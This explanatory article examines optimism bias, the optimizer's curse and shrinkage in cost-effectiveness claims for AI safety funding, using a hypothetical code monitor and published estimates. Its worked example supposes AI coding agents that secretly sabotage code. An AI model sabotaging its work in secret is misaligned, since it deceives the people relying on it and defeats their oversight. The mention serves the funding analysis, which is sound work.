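# Correcting optimism in cost-effectiveness claims for AI safety work

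## What goes into a cost-effectiveness claim, and where can optimism enter?

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. The gravest such harm is an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a loss of control over the future from which humanity could not recover. The field includes technical research on making AI models do what people intend, evaluations (tests of what a model can do and how it behaves), and work on rules for AI companies. Foundations, governments, individual donors and AI companies fund this work, but they cannot fund everything. Anyone who chooses between projects relies on a cost-effectiveness claim, a statement of how much good an activity does per unit of money. Some claims include a number, but many are only implied, as when a funder prefers one proposal to another at the same price.

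People tend to expect their own plans to cost less, finish sooner and achieve more than they actually do, which is known as optimism bias. A cost-effectiveness claim about AI safety work depends on a series of guesses, and optimism can enter each of them, so correcting the claim is harder than discounting a single guess.

### A working formula

One can write the value of a safety project per dollar like this:

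> value per dollar = (size of the risk addressed × share removed if the project works × chance that it works × chance that others adopt it × share that would not have happened anyway) ÷ cost

In a hypothetical project of a common type, three engineers ask a foundation for $1.5 million to spend two years building a monitor, a program that checks the work of AI coding agents and raises an alarm when an agent secretly sabotages the code.

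The size of the risk is the probability of the harm that the monitor targets, in this case a catastrophe that begins with sabotaged software. The engineers put it at 2%. There is no record of past catastrophes from which to estimate this figure, yet the claimed benefit depends heavily on it. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that moves computing power from its customers to safety research. If the probability of catastrophe starts at 75%, the extra research lowers it by 24 percentage points, to 51%. If it starts at 25%, the same research lowers it by 11 points, to 14%. Gan describes these numbers as resting on risk judgements rather than on estimated probabilities.

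The share removed is the fraction of that risk that the monitor would eliminate if it works. The engineers estimate 5%, because some forms of sabotage would escape any code monitor. This share can depend on the size of the risk. In Gan's model, the research removes 32% of the larger risk and 44% of the smaller one, so an advocate who combined the larger risk with the 44% share would claim a reduction of 33 percentage points instead of the model's 24.

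The next factor is the chance that the project works. The monitor may miss subtle sabotage, or raise so many false alarms that people ignore it, and the engineers give it a 30% chance of working. AI companies then have to use it, since a monitor that is only used in a demonstration removes no risk. The engineers put the chance of adoption at 40%. This has to be the chance of adoption *given that the monitor works* for it to be correct to multiply it by the 30%.

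The last term in the brackets concerns the counterfactual, what would have happened without the intervention. If the companies would have built a similar monitor a year later, the project deserves credit only for that year. The engineers claim 25% of the benefit. The UK government's *Green Book* (2026), its manual for judging spending proposals, uses "deadweight" for outcomes that would have happened anyway and "additionality" for those the intervention causes. It also warns that "business as usual" does not mean that everyone does nothing, and that overestimating its risks makes acting look better than it is. This term is hard to estimate in AI safety because so many people work on the same thing. *lukeprog's Quick takes*, a series of short forum posts, attributes most concrete progress on the worst AI risks to dozens of people working for years, largely out of sight. If ten groups each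 contribute to a new rule and each claims full credit, a funder who adds up the claims will count the rule ten times.

The budget understates the project's cost because it leaves out the hours that company staff will spend installing the monitor and any safety work the three engineers would have done in other jobs.

The five figures multiply to 0.00003, a 30-in-a-million reduction in the probability of catastrophe. Some people in the field call a one-in-a-million reduction a microdoom. The project costs $1.5 million, so its claimed cost-effectiveness is 20 microdooms per million dollars.

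### How errors multiply

Now suppose that the engineers have overstated each of the five factors by 30%.

| Term | Engineers' figure | True figure |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the risk | 2% | 1.5% |
| Share removed if it works | 5% | 3.8% |
| Chance that it works | 30% | 23% |
| Chance that others adopt it | 40% | 31% |
| Share that would not have happened anyway | 25% | 19% |
| Microdooms per million dollars | 20 | 5.4 |

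A reviewer who checked the list line by line would probably accept every entry, because it is hard to say with confidence that a monitor has a 23% chance of working rather than a 30% chance. Yet the overall claim is 3.7 times too high, because the 30% errors in the five factors multiply together (1.3^5 ≈ 3.7). If the project also costs 30% more than planned, the claim is 4.8 times too high. Without the cost overrun, errors of 50% in each factor would make it 7.6 times too high, and doubling every factor would make it 32 times too high.

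The total grows so fast because all the errors are in the same direction. If the engineers had instead missed each factor by the same ratio of 1.3 but at random, sometimes high and sometimes low, many of the errors would cancel, and the product would typically be off by a ratio of about 1.8 in either direction. A modest but consistent bias therefore distorts the result more than random errors of the same size. One cautious estimate isn't enough to correct it. If four factors are 30% too high and the fifth is 30% too low, the result is still twice what it should be.

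To undo an expected overstatement of 3.7 times, a funder would multiply the claim by a correction factor of 0.27, regardless of when the benefit arrives. People often call this "discounting" the claim, but economists use that word for time preference, the practice of counting a benefit for less because it arrives later. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance* on discounting sets the British rate at 3.5% a year for short-term proposals, so a benefit ten years away counts for about 71% of what it would today. Under the *Green Book*, officials should make this adjustment and, separately, raise their estimates of costs and durations and lower their estimates of benefits to allow for optimism.

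*Top-Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2021) recounts how NASA corrected an optimistic cost estimate for the Apollo programme. Cost engineers first estimated $10 billion. NASA's leadership told them they were wrong to assume that everything would work, and they raised the estimate to $13 billion. The leadership then raised it to $20 billion, and the programme came in on budget. The increase was jokingly called the "administrator's discount", with "discount" meaning an allowance for error.

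### Honest optimism, strategy and noise

A correction factor adjusts for the size of an error but doesn't address its cause. The cause matters because a remedy that works when forecasters are honestly overoptimistic may be useless when they exaggerate on purpose.

Psychologists have long documented sincere error. In *Intuitive Prediction*, a report for the US Department of Defense, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) described the planning fallacy, which is people's tendency to underestimate how long their projects will take even when they have missed many earlier deadlines. They wrote that wishful thinking is sometimes to blame, but that the error often appears even when underestimating carries a penalty. They attributed it to planners thinking through the parts of their current plan and neglecting how similar plans turned out. Each thing that could go wrong looks unlikely, and people are bad at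 judging how small chances accumulate. If the monitor depends on ten independent steps that each have a 95% chance of going right, the chance that all ten do is about 60%. Later writers extended the term "planning fallacy" to include underestimated costs and overestimated benefits.

Kahneman was once part of a team that underestimated how long its work would take, a case Flyvbjerg (2006) retells in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*. The team was developing a school curriculum in Israel, and each member wrote down how many more months the work would take. Their estimates ranged from 18 to 30. Someone then asked the team's specialist in curriculum development how long comparable teams had taken. The specialist recalled that about 40% had never finished and the rest had needed seven to ten years. The team continued anyway and finished eight years later, and the curriculum was little used.

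The forecasts on the slips of paper took the inside view, which means they were based on the details of the plan and the people carrying it out. The specialist's recollection provided the outside view, which ignores those details and is based on how similar projects ended. Reference class forecasting is a formal procedure for taking the outside view.

Other forecasters deliberately make their forecasts too favourable to win approval or money, which is called strategic misrepresentation. Flyvbjerg quotes a consultant who asked an engineer why cost estimates always came out too low. The engineer answered that "if we gave the true expected outcome costs nothing would be built". Flyvbjerg and Kahneman debated whether honest optimism or strategic misrepresentation was the right explanation, in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2003 and later in person, and concluded that both were. Where stakes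 and organisational pressure are low, honest optimism should account for most of the error. Where someone powerful is determined to have the project, deliberate distortion probably accounts for more, though ordinary optimism is still present. Errors in the estimate for a $1.5 million monitor would therefore tend to be honest, although its engineers do compete for scarce grants and a reviewer can hardly check their figure for adoption. Deliberate distortion would be considerably more likely in a safety plan that an AI company needed to get permission to sell a product.

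Noise is error that makes a forecaster as likely to guess high as low. Flyvbjerg (2005), in *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects*, rejects it as the main explanation for inaccurate transport forecasts. He argues that if poor data and honest mistakes were to blame, errors would centre on zero and forecasts would have improved over the decades, but neither has happened. Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Optimism bias in project appraisal*, show that the argument from average error fails. Forecasts can be right on average across all proposals but too optimistic for the approved ones, because an error in a proposal's favour helps it win approval (the optimizer's curse). They do not claim that nobody lies, only that overruns cannot prove it. The lack of improvement is also weaker evidence than it looks. Kahneman and Dan Lovallo objected in the 2003 exchange that this argument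 assumes experts learn from their own and other people's mistakes.

A funder who sees that past safety projects fell short cannot tell why from the shortfall alone, and may have to act against several causes at once. An honest optimist wants to be accurate and will generally use a record of past outcomes if given one, but a strategic forecaster will look for the most flattering record. *Quality Control and Due Diligence in Project Management* (2013) concedes that people can game any forecasting method, and argues that better methods must be paired with incentives that reward accurate forecasts and penalise inaccurate ones. Neither honesty nor incentives help much against noise. Correcting for it requires more evidence or, where none is available, shrinkage, which means moving an estimate towards what is typical of similar projects, and further the noisier it is. A flat cut to every estimate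 is the crudest remedy. As Eliasson and Fosgerau point out, it leaves the ranking of projects unchanged, though it gives a better idea of what the whole budget will buy.

### Why AI safety gives little feedback

Railway planners eventually find out what their railway cost and how many people ride on it. The engineers in the example will find out what their monitor cost, and they can test whether it catches sabotage that they plant themselves, but they will never find out whether it prevented a catastrophe. They are trying to prevent a rare event, and a world in which the risk fell by 30 in a million looks just like one in which it did not fall. *AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic sector*, an academic chapter on donors in this field, makes the related point that the harms may appear only in the future, which limits what anyone can learn now about which strategies work.

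Governance work poses further evaluation problems. *AI governance work needs much better monitoring* argues for more measurement but acknowledges that randomised trials are usually impossible, that results can take years, and that several groups often work on the same issue, with no clear way to divide the credit. People in the field also disagree about what good regulation would be, so funders may disagree about whether even a clear victory was a benefit or a harm.

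Claims therefore rest on proxies, which are observable stand-ins for the outcome of interest. The *2025 Letter from the CEO* from Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety, cites the portion of safety staff at major companies and government institutes who came through MATS, a training programme that Coefficient Giving supported early. *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions* uses uptake as its proxy, measured by whether a named outside actor will take a costly and publicly recorded action that stakes something on the project's work by the end of 2028. That question is sensible and answerable, but it bears mainly on adoption, one term of the formula, and to some extent on whether the project works. It does not test the size of the risk or the share removed.

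Even adoption can be hard to see, so a project can do better than its public record suggests. FutureSearch's *AI safety grant donor forecasts* considered whether two qualifying organisations would publicly document their use of tools from Transluce, which builds software for examining AI models. According to FutureSearch, many laboratories and institutes already used the tools privately, but they seldom name a toolmaker in an official evaluation.

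Funders can also underestimate a project's promise. Coefficient Giving recalls that some of its early grants with the largest effects had not looked especially promising when it made them. This recollection comes from a letter by its chief executive, who could choose which examples to include, so it is thin evidence about how often funders aim too low. Better evidence would be hard to collect because projects that funders reject as unpromising usually leave no results to compare with the forecasts.

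## What has been claimed about the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work?

Few people have published cost-effectiveness estimates for AI safety work, and they measure different things: reductions in the chance of catastrophe, years of research, minutes of video watched, or the share of national income worth spending. Nearly every estimate depends mostly on one or two assumptions, and usually nobody has data for them.

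### Microdooms per career

A 2023 post on an effective altruism forum estimated how many microdooms (one-in-a-million chances of existential catastrophe) one person averts by working on AI safety. Its author called the models extremely naive and assumed an existential risk from AI of more than 20%.

| Model | What the author assumed | Microdooms per career |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic returns | A workforce of ideal size would cut the risk by 20 percentage points, and each extra person adds less than the one before | 49 |
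| Pareto distribution | The 350 people already in the field cut the risk by 10 points, and a tenth of them account for 90% of the effect | Median 31, mean 286 |
| Linear growth | Expanding from 350 people to 10,000 would cut the risk by 10 points | 10 |

The mean of 286 is the assumed total of ten percentage points, or 100,000 microdooms, divided by the headcount of 350. The Pareto distribution affects only how that total is split among people, and the split is so unequal that the mean is higher than the 90th percentile, 269. The linear result is the same 100,000 microdooms divided by the 9,650 people still to be hired. Neither figure uses any observation of what AI safety researchers have achieved.

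An ideal workforce of 100,000 people reproduces the logarithmic model's result. On that curve, the first 350 people have together removed about 10 percentage points of risk, or about 290 microdooms each on average, but the next person to join would remove only 49. A donor's money can only pay for the next person, so quoting the field's average would overstate the value of a new hire about sixfold, even if every estimate of the field's achievements were correct.

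These estimates are per career, but a funder needs them per dollar. If a career lasts 30 years and costs $200,000 a year, they range from 1.7 microdooms per million dollars in the linear model to 48 for the Pareto mean. Both the claimed 20 and the corrected 5.4 for the hypothetical code monitor described earlier fall inside that range, so a reviewer could not use these models to catch the exaggeration. Other estimates from forum discussions are lower, at 0.8 microdooms per million dollars ($1.2 million per microdoom), or 0.4 ($2.5 million per microdoom) once the field has spent $3 billion.

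The 2023 post also converts this result into dollars. One millionth of the world's population is 8,000 people. GiveWell, which recommends charities, mostly in global health, finds ones that save a life for roughly $5,000, so averting a microdoom would be worth $40 million. At that value, even the linear model makes one career worth $400 million, or about $13 million a year. A later calculator for early-career researchers also allows for the chance that someone else would have done the same job. With inputs that its author considers very conservative, it estimates that a researcher's work is worth as much as donating a few million dollars a year.

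All three of the 2023 models assume that extra work on AI safety cannot make matters worse. Rethink Priorities, a research group, allows for harm in a model that compares spending across causes. One set of inputs gives a project against extinction risk a 97.3% chance of having no effect. If the project does have an effect, there is a 30% chance that it raises the risk, by 30% as much as a success would lower it. With these inputs, the possible harm reduces the expected benefit by only about 13%. But when users choose settings that give extra weight to bad outcomes, almost all the estimates turn negative. A correction factor cannot make them positive, because multiplying an estimate by a positive number never changes its sign.

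### Research years and viewer-minutes

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, commissioned models that measure programmes for recruiting and training researchers by the research they add, which avoids guessing at the probability of catastrophe. The unit is the quality-adjusted research year, which is a year's work by a research scientist of average ability on a subject as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, the study of how to stop AI models failing on inputs designed to fool them. A professor's year counts ten times as much as a research scientist's, and an engineer's or doctoral student's year counts a tenth as much. The models treat research on trojans, which are hidden behaviours planted in an AI model, as ten times more relevant than adversarial robustness. A programme's benefit is the number of adjusted years with it minus the number without it.

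| Programme | Cost | Adjusted research years | Years per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social event at NeurIPS, a large AI conference | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Safety workshop at NeurIPS | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge, a prize competition | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Student group | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Atlas, a fellowship for young people with aims beyond AI safety | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |

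According to the table, the social event produced research years at about $35 each. It cost about $15 per participant, and the organisers counted anyone who stayed longer than five minutes as a participant. That cost implies about 350 participants and an average of more than five months of adjusted research from each.

The modellers get this result by assuming a very small change in behaviour that lasts for decades. They illustrate the method with a programme that costs $100,000 and reaches 100 researchers. If more relevant work by each researcher adds 0.01 of an adjusted year annually for 60 years, the programme yields 60 adjusted years, or 600 per million dollars. The full models also account for people leaving the field, changes in productivity over a career and time preference, which together cut the results for the three conference programmes about fourteenfold. Even so, an event that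 costs little per head and attracts many professors scores extremely well if it changes their behaviour even slightly.

Nobody measured how much the programmes changed what participants worked on. When a reader asked where the figures came from, the modellers explained that they had asked people with experience of the programmes what participants worked on before and after, and had combined the answers with the Center's own view of which subjects matter. They acknowledged that this method was not robust and recommended comparing participants' research records with those of a control group. They also calculated that choosing between two plausible views about relevance could change a programme's estimated final impact more than a thousandfold. A control group might show whether a workshop redirects 10% of its participants' work, but a shift of 1% would be very hard to distinguish from chance,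 and the highest scores depend on small shifts like this.

Time preference also affects how programmes for students compare with programmes for established researchers. The modellers treat research as losing 20% of its value for each year it is delayed, because early work can shape a young field. They would give up one research year today only for at least six research years eight years from now. Someone who thought that safety research gained 20% in value each year, because later researchers could study more advanced models, would accept 0.23 research years.

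In 2025 Austin and Abramovitch, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, used another intermediate measure to rank video channels. They wanted a unit that would let donors compare AI safety projects as health economists compare treatments, and they began with videos because viewing figures are easy to collect. Their formula is:

> quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × video length × share watched × audience × fidelity × alignment

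The audience weight is 1 for an average person worldwide and higher for more influential viewers. Fidelity measures how well a video conveys an important message, compared with an average video by Robert Miles, a well-known maker of AI safety explainers. Alignment runs from −1 to 1 and depends on how closely the message matches what the evaluator wants said.

Good channels delivered 150 to 300 quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar. For comparison, paying YouTube to promote an existing video buys about 8 minutes per dollar, and paying people the average global income to watch would buy 10, but neither figure is quality-adjusted. Miles's channel had about 32 million viewer-minutes for an estimated $1 million, or about 32 minutes per dollar before any weighting, four times as many as promotion. The audience weight multiplies that by 12. Austin and Abramovitch gave Miles's audience this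 high rating because nearly everyone they asked named Miles first, and a few people said the videos had helped bring them into the field. One creator on the list objected that Miles was simply the earliest AI safety YouTuber and one of the few who appear on camera.

That creator also found errors in the data. The ranking gave the creator's short clips 18 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. The creator replied that the clips had cost $8,000, not $24,000, and that the viewing time was off by an order of magnitude, and recalculated the score as 389. Another error favored a podcast, which was credited with 17 million views but had about 1 million. Rational Animations, which makes animated explainers, actually cost $4.4 million, about a quarter more than public grant records had indicated. These errors went in both directions, so they look more like noise than optimism, but they could still have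 led a donor to fund the wrong channel.

A more basic criticism is that the ranking measures how much people watch, not the change donors want to bring about. *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* cites a video in which Siliconversations, a small channel, urged viewers to email their political representatives about AI. It had at most 80,000 views and prompted more than 2,000 emails, at least one for every 40 views. A Rational Animations video made with the same campaign group had about 18 times as many views but led to far fewer emails. Responding to such criticism, Abramovitch agreed that the real aims were engagement, career changes, protests and letters to government, but argued that longer viewing makes action more likely.

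*Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* proposes multiplying views by the number of successful calls to action per view, and then by weights for neglectedness and originality. Counting actions brings the measure closer to what donors care about. But it favours actions people take immediately, since a video that starts someone on a career change may show no result for years. The two weights are also judgements, which can be too optimistic. Actions such as emailing a politician are also only a proxy for making AI systems safer.

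### How much a country should spend

Economists have started from the other end and asked what it would be worth paying to avoid a catastrophe. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, models a one-time risk of extinction that spending can reduce:

> δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx)

Here δ(x) is the risk that remains when each of N people spends x, δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of the risk that money could ever remove, and α is how effective the spending is. Jones sets α using a more intuitive number, ξ, the share of the removable risk that would disappear if a country spent its entire GDP on the problem for one year.

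In the baseline, the risk δ₀ is 1%, and φ and ξ are both one half. Spending therefore cannot remove half of the risk, and a year's GDP removes half of the rest, which lowers the total to 0.75%, as Jones states in slides from August 2025. If an American life is valued at $10 million and future generations are given no weight, optimal spending in the model is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years.

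Jones assumes the effectiveness figure, ξ, and cites no data for it. To allow for uncertainty, Jones ran 10 million simulations, drawing ξ evenly from between 0 and 0.99 and the other inputs from their own ranges. Recommended spending averaged 8.1% of GDP but was zero in a third of the simulations. If ξ alone falls from 0.5 to 0.2, recommended spending drops from 15.8% to 7.2% of GDP, and at 0.1 it is zero. In an article for Stanford's business school, Gilson (2026) quotes Jones as saying he can't give the exact right number.

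The baseline also seems to fail a simple check. At $10 million a life, cutting everyone's risk of death by 0.25 percentage points is worth $25,000 a person. Spending a year's GDP to achieve that would cost about $85,000 a person, more than three times what it is worth, yet the baseline's optimal spending is more than a year and a half of GDP over the decade. The discrepancy appears to arise because the condition for optimal spending includes the risk reduction from ten years of payments but the cost of only one. With all ten years of cost included, even the first dollar would buy only about 40 cents' worth of safety, so the optimal baseline spending would be zero. A higher starting risk would reverse that. At 5%, the first dollar would buy about two dollars' worth of safety, and Jones cites a survey of AI researchers whose median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question.

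Jones's baseline is also far less favourable per dollar than the forum's estimates. Spending a year of American GDP, about $29 trillion, removes 2,500 microdooms, at nearly $12 billion each. The linear model of 2023 implied about $600,000 each, roughly 20,000 times less. Adjusting for the forum post's starting risk, which was at least 20 times larger, still leaves a gap of about a thousandfold. Much of that gap may come from the scale of spending, since Jones estimates the effect of trillions of dollars and the forum post estimates the effect of one more researcher. But in Jones's equation the first dollars are hardly more effective than later ones, so it is a poor guide to what a small field could do with its next million dollars.

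A large recommended budget is not a claim of high cost-effectiveness, though it is easily mistaken for one. Impatient_Longtermist (2025), in *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude), compared Jones's results with global AI safety spending of just over $100 million in 2024 and concluded that the United States alone should spend 3,000 to 15,000 times more. One reader asked how much risk reduction a dollar buys, which this summary left out. The recommended budget can fall even as each dollar becomes more effective. When Jones raises ξ from 0.5 to 0.8, the budget falls from 15.8% to 12.5% of GDP, because less spending is needed. Another reader pointed out that health charities save lives for about $5,000 each, a two-thousandth of the value Jones places on a life. A project can therefore be well worth its cost by Jones's valuation and still do less good than giving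 the same money to health charities.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) estimates how much consumption humanity would give up to remove the risk completely. For a 10% chance of immediate extinction, the estimate is 87.5% of consumption every year, forever. The paper compares such figures with actual spending and calls the underinvestment "colossal". But the figures leave out the effect of spending, and no research programme can guarantee safety. In terms of the working formula, the paper estimates the value of removing the whole risk and treats success and adoption as certain.

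Their results also depend heavily on attitudes to risk. Growiec and Prettner calculate the highest chance of extinction that a planner would accept in exchange for AI that raised economic growth to 30% a year. The limit is 0.28% with their preferred degree of risk aversion and 45% with a moderately lower one. Evidence about safety research could not settle which degree of risk aversion is right, because that depends on what people value.

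Gan's model does include what safety work achieves, but it measures cost in services that an AI company's customers lose and contains no prices. Gan estimates the productivity of safety research from a judgement by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that a stricter safety regime would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. Gan treats that regime as a 12-month pause and chooses a rate of learning that gives the same reduction. At that rate, a year of safety research with 5% of a company's computing power lowers all later danger by about 64%. Gan acknowledges that this reading of the judgement is a modelling choice and that it "makes safety research productive".

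Additional computing power has a smaller effect in the model. Half of the learning needs no dedicated computing power, and doubling the share of computing power devoted to safety speeds up learning by only about a fifth. These proportions are assumptions too, and the model's fall from 75% to 51% depends on them.

### Could there be a GiveWell for AI safety?

GiveWell publishes its cost-effectiveness estimates for global health charities so that donors can inspect the calculations and change the inputs. People have repeatedly asked for an equivalent in AI safety. Sceptics answer that GiveWell can do this because others have run randomised trials of bed nets and medicines, and that nobody can run such trials on preventing the end of the world. Even with trial evidence, GiveWell does not choose programmes by estimated cost-effectiveness alone, and its co-founder Holden Karnofsky has argued against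 taking such estimates literally.

In *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, NunoSempere (2026) assesses possible evaluation methods. He calls randomised trials "impossible" and Shapley values, which divide credit among everyone who contributed to a result, "even more impossible". Natural experiments, in which chance or circumstance creates a comparison group, are unlikely to turn up. Direct estimates of risk reduction are feasible with effort, but he rates them only "maybe". He recommends two methods without reservation, which are estimating intermediate outputs and checking whether a claim is roughly plausible.

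*'GiveWell for AI Safety'* (2025) set out to compare the cost-effectiveness of donations to more than 50 organisations but did not produce a ranking. It soon turned to sorting them by how they hoped to reduce risk. Some use tests, audits and campaigns for standards to try to ensure that companies release AI models only when it is safe. Others develop the techniques that would make models safe. The paper narrowed the second group to 13 nonprofits concerned with AI far more capable than people, found six that were openly seeking donations, and reports being "pretty unsure" how to rank them. Long feedback loops and the chance of doing serious harm were among the obstacles. The exercise took only about 20 hours, so it shows that the task is difficult but doesn't show that it is impossible.

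Those who favour rough estimates reply that funders compare projects whether or not they write the comparison down. Austin and Abramovitch argue that even if AI safety is the most important problem in the world, its funds are limited and some uses of them are better than others. The Center for AI Safety's modellers add that an explicit model lets people see which assumption they disagree about. Secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to learn how funders choose projects. According to *‘GiveWell for AI Safety’*, the director of one organisation that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had turned down claimed not to know its criteria. Longview Philanthropy, which advises people who give more than $100,000 a year to AI safety, uses cost-effectiveness estimates, but the same piece found only three featured AI grants from which to infer its reasoning.

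The YouTube ranking supports both sides. Because Austin and Abramovitch published their numbers, a creator could expose a twentyfold error that might have gone unnoticed in a private spreadsheet. But the disputes that could be settled were about views and costs, for which records exist. Whether Miles's audience deserved a weight of 12 remained a matter of opinion. A public evaluator of AI safety projects would probably face the same limit, since no records exist for the size of the risk or the share of it that a project removes.

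This limitation matters less when the projects are alike. If two groups build monitors for the same kind of sabotage, the probability of a catastrophe from sabotage appears in both estimates and cancels when a funder divides one by the other. The funder can then compare the groups on cost, on how much planted sabotage their monitors catch and on how many companies install them. *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* similarly suggests comparing podcasts with podcasts and short clips with short clips. This method cannot be used to decide whether a monitor is a better purchase than a podcast, which is the kind of comparison that donors choosing between whole fields need to make.

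Better estimates would also need funders willing to act on them. NunoSempere wrote the review of methods several years before publishing it on the forum in July 2026, and introduced it by saying that the "idiosyncrasies of funding institutions" had since made such work seem not worth the effort.

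## Why does the best-looking option tend to disappoint?

Even when a funder's forecasters have no optimism bias, so that their errors average zero, the project with the highest estimate turns out worse than expected on average. This happens because choosing the highest estimate favours projects that the forecasters happened to overrate. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006.

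### Three options worth nothing

Smith and Winkler's simplest case has three options, each truly worth zero. An analyst estimates each one separately, with errors that follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. The errors average zero and have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1, so about two thirds of them fall between -1 and 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, a result Ben-Haim (2019) reproduces in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. All three estimates fall below zero only one time in eight, and the other seven times the analyst recommends a worthless option as if it had some value.

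The exaggeration grows with the number of options. It averages 0.56 standard deviations with two options, 1.03 with four, 1.54 with ten and about 2 with thirty. A funder who reads more proposals may find a better one, but is also more likely to come across one that somebody has badly overrated.

Ben-Haim also gives a short proof that does not require the options to be equal or the errors to be normal. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's, and its true value is no higher. Its estimate minus its true value is therefore at least as large as the same difference for the truly best option. Since the estimates are unbiased, that difference averages zero for the truly best option, so it averages zero or more for the chosen one.

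Similar effects are common outside philanthropy. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives the example of second dates, which tend to be less exciting than first ones, presumably because people arrange them only after an unusually good first date. The lowest bidder for a building contract has probably underestimated the cost, which economists call the winner's curse.

If every estimate is equally noisy, the option with the highest estimate is still the best bet, even though the funder expects too much from it. The statistician Andrew Gelman makes this point in *The optimizer’s curse* (2026). He and two colleagues published a similar analysis in 2007, working independently of Smith and Winkler. Gelman and his colleagues considered someone who picks the better-looking of two options in each of many situations, then adds up the winning estimates to value the whole plan. The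 total is systematically too high. A foundation that funds the most promising proposal in each of ten fields would make the same mistake if it added up the ten claims to forecast what its budget will achieve.

The optimizer's curse is weaker when the options' estimates share errors. Suppose two options are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same fixed amount. If we choose the option with the higher estimate, picking at random when they tie, the chosen option's estimate is too high 75% of the time when the errors are independent, but only 50% of the time when they always match, so selection then adds no bias. Estimates for two monitors that target the same kind of sabotage share any error in the probability of catastrophe, though that error can still make both monitors look better than a malaria charity.

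### The shrinkage formula

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as a noisy measurement and combine it with a prior, which is a description of what one would expect of such an option before seeing the estimate. The simplest version uses normal distributions for both and needs five symbols:

- μ is the option's true value, which nobody observes.
- m is the average true value of similar options.
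- σ_μ is the standard deviation of true values around that average, or how much the options really differ.
- V is the estimate.
- σ_V is the standard deviation of the estimate's error.

Bayes' rule gives the plausibility of each possible true value once the estimate is in. One multiplies how plausible that value was beforehand by how likely it was to produce this estimate:

> plausibility of μ ∝ e^(−(μ − m)²/2σ_μ²) × e^(−(V − μ)²/2σ_V²)

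The first factor shrinks as μ moves away from the typical value, and the second shrinks as μ moves away from the estimate. Their product is another normal curve, so its peak is also its average. At the peak the two pulls balance:

> (μ − m)/σ_μ² = (V − μ)/σ_V²

Solving for μ gives the corrected estimate:

> corrected estimate = αV + (1 − α)m, where α = 1/(1 + (σ_V/σ_μ)²)

The weight on the estimate, α, depends only on the size of the errors relative to the real differences. It is 0.8 if the errors are half as large, 0.5 if they are the same size, 0.2 if they are twice as large and about 0.01 if they are ten times as large. If a typical option is worth nothing, m is zero and α is the correction factor.

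This removes the curse because the corrected figure is the average true value of all the options that would have received the same estimate. Picking the option with the highest corrected figure therefore causes no disappointment on average, provided the prior and the size of the errors are right. The formula assumes unbiased estimates, so if forecasters also lean towards optimism, a funder has to remove that bias as well.

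BeerAdvocate, a website that ranks beers, used a version of the same calculation. It in effect gave every beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average score of 3.66 out of 5. A beer with three real reviews, all perfect, would score 3.97, while one with a hundred perfect reviews would score 4.88.

### What happens when some estimates are noisier

A forum post that Gelman recommends tests the formula in a toy model of charity evaluation. Its author simulated 30 interventions whose true effects averaged zero lives saved per million dollars, with a standard deviation of 100. The evaluator's errors had a standard deviation of 50. Over ten thousand runs, the top-ranked intervention's estimate was typically about 50 lives too high, or about 25% above the truth. This matches the formula. With errors half as large as the real differences, α is 0.8, so an intervention estimated to save 250 lives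 should save 200 on average, which makes the estimate 25% too high. Once the author applied the correction, overestimates and underestimates were equally common.

The author then made half of the interventions "speculative", meaning that their true effects came from the same distribution as before but the errors in their estimates were four times as large. An evaluator who picked the highest estimate chose a speculative intervention 93% of the time, and it was usually the wrong choice. Ignoring the speculative group saved nearly twice as many lives as picking the highest estimate overall.

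| | Well-evidenced | Speculative |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of true effects | 100 | 100 |
| Standard deviation of errors | 50 | 200 |
| Weight on the estimate (α) | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Average estimate for the best-looking of 15 | 194 | 388 |
| Average lives it actually saves | 155 | 78 |

The last two rows follow from the formula. The best-looking speculative intervention appears twice as good as its well-evidenced rival but is actually half as good. Shrinkage, unlike a flat cut, changes the ranking, because a speculative estimate must be four times as high as a well-evidenced one to tie with it. With shrinkage, the evaluator picked well-evidenced interventions 90% of the time and chose correctly in about 75% of runs.

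AI safety estimates are almost certainly noisier than those in global health, which can draw on randomised trials. The forum estimates described earlier differ by a factor of up to 120, though part of that gap comes from asking different questions. Donors may also select more than once. Someone who chooses AI safety from a dozen causes because it has the highest estimated value, then chooses an organisation and a project the same way, favours overestimates at all three steps.

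The toy model assumes that both groups have the same true effects, so it doesn't show that speculative work is worse. Many people fund AI safety because they think its best projects do far more good than the best health charities. If the true values of speculative interventions also varied four times as much, α would be 0.8 for both groups and the correction would favour neither.

### Karnofsky's case for much larger cuts

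Holden Karnofsky had reached a related conclusion without mentioning the curse. In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), he criticised donors who multiply rough guesses together, treat the result as the value of a donation and rank charities by it. Such a donor has no reason to prefer a solid estimate to a wild one. The donor would sooner give $1,000 to medical research that might, at a wild guess, save two lives than ruin a $1,000 suit to save a drowning child.

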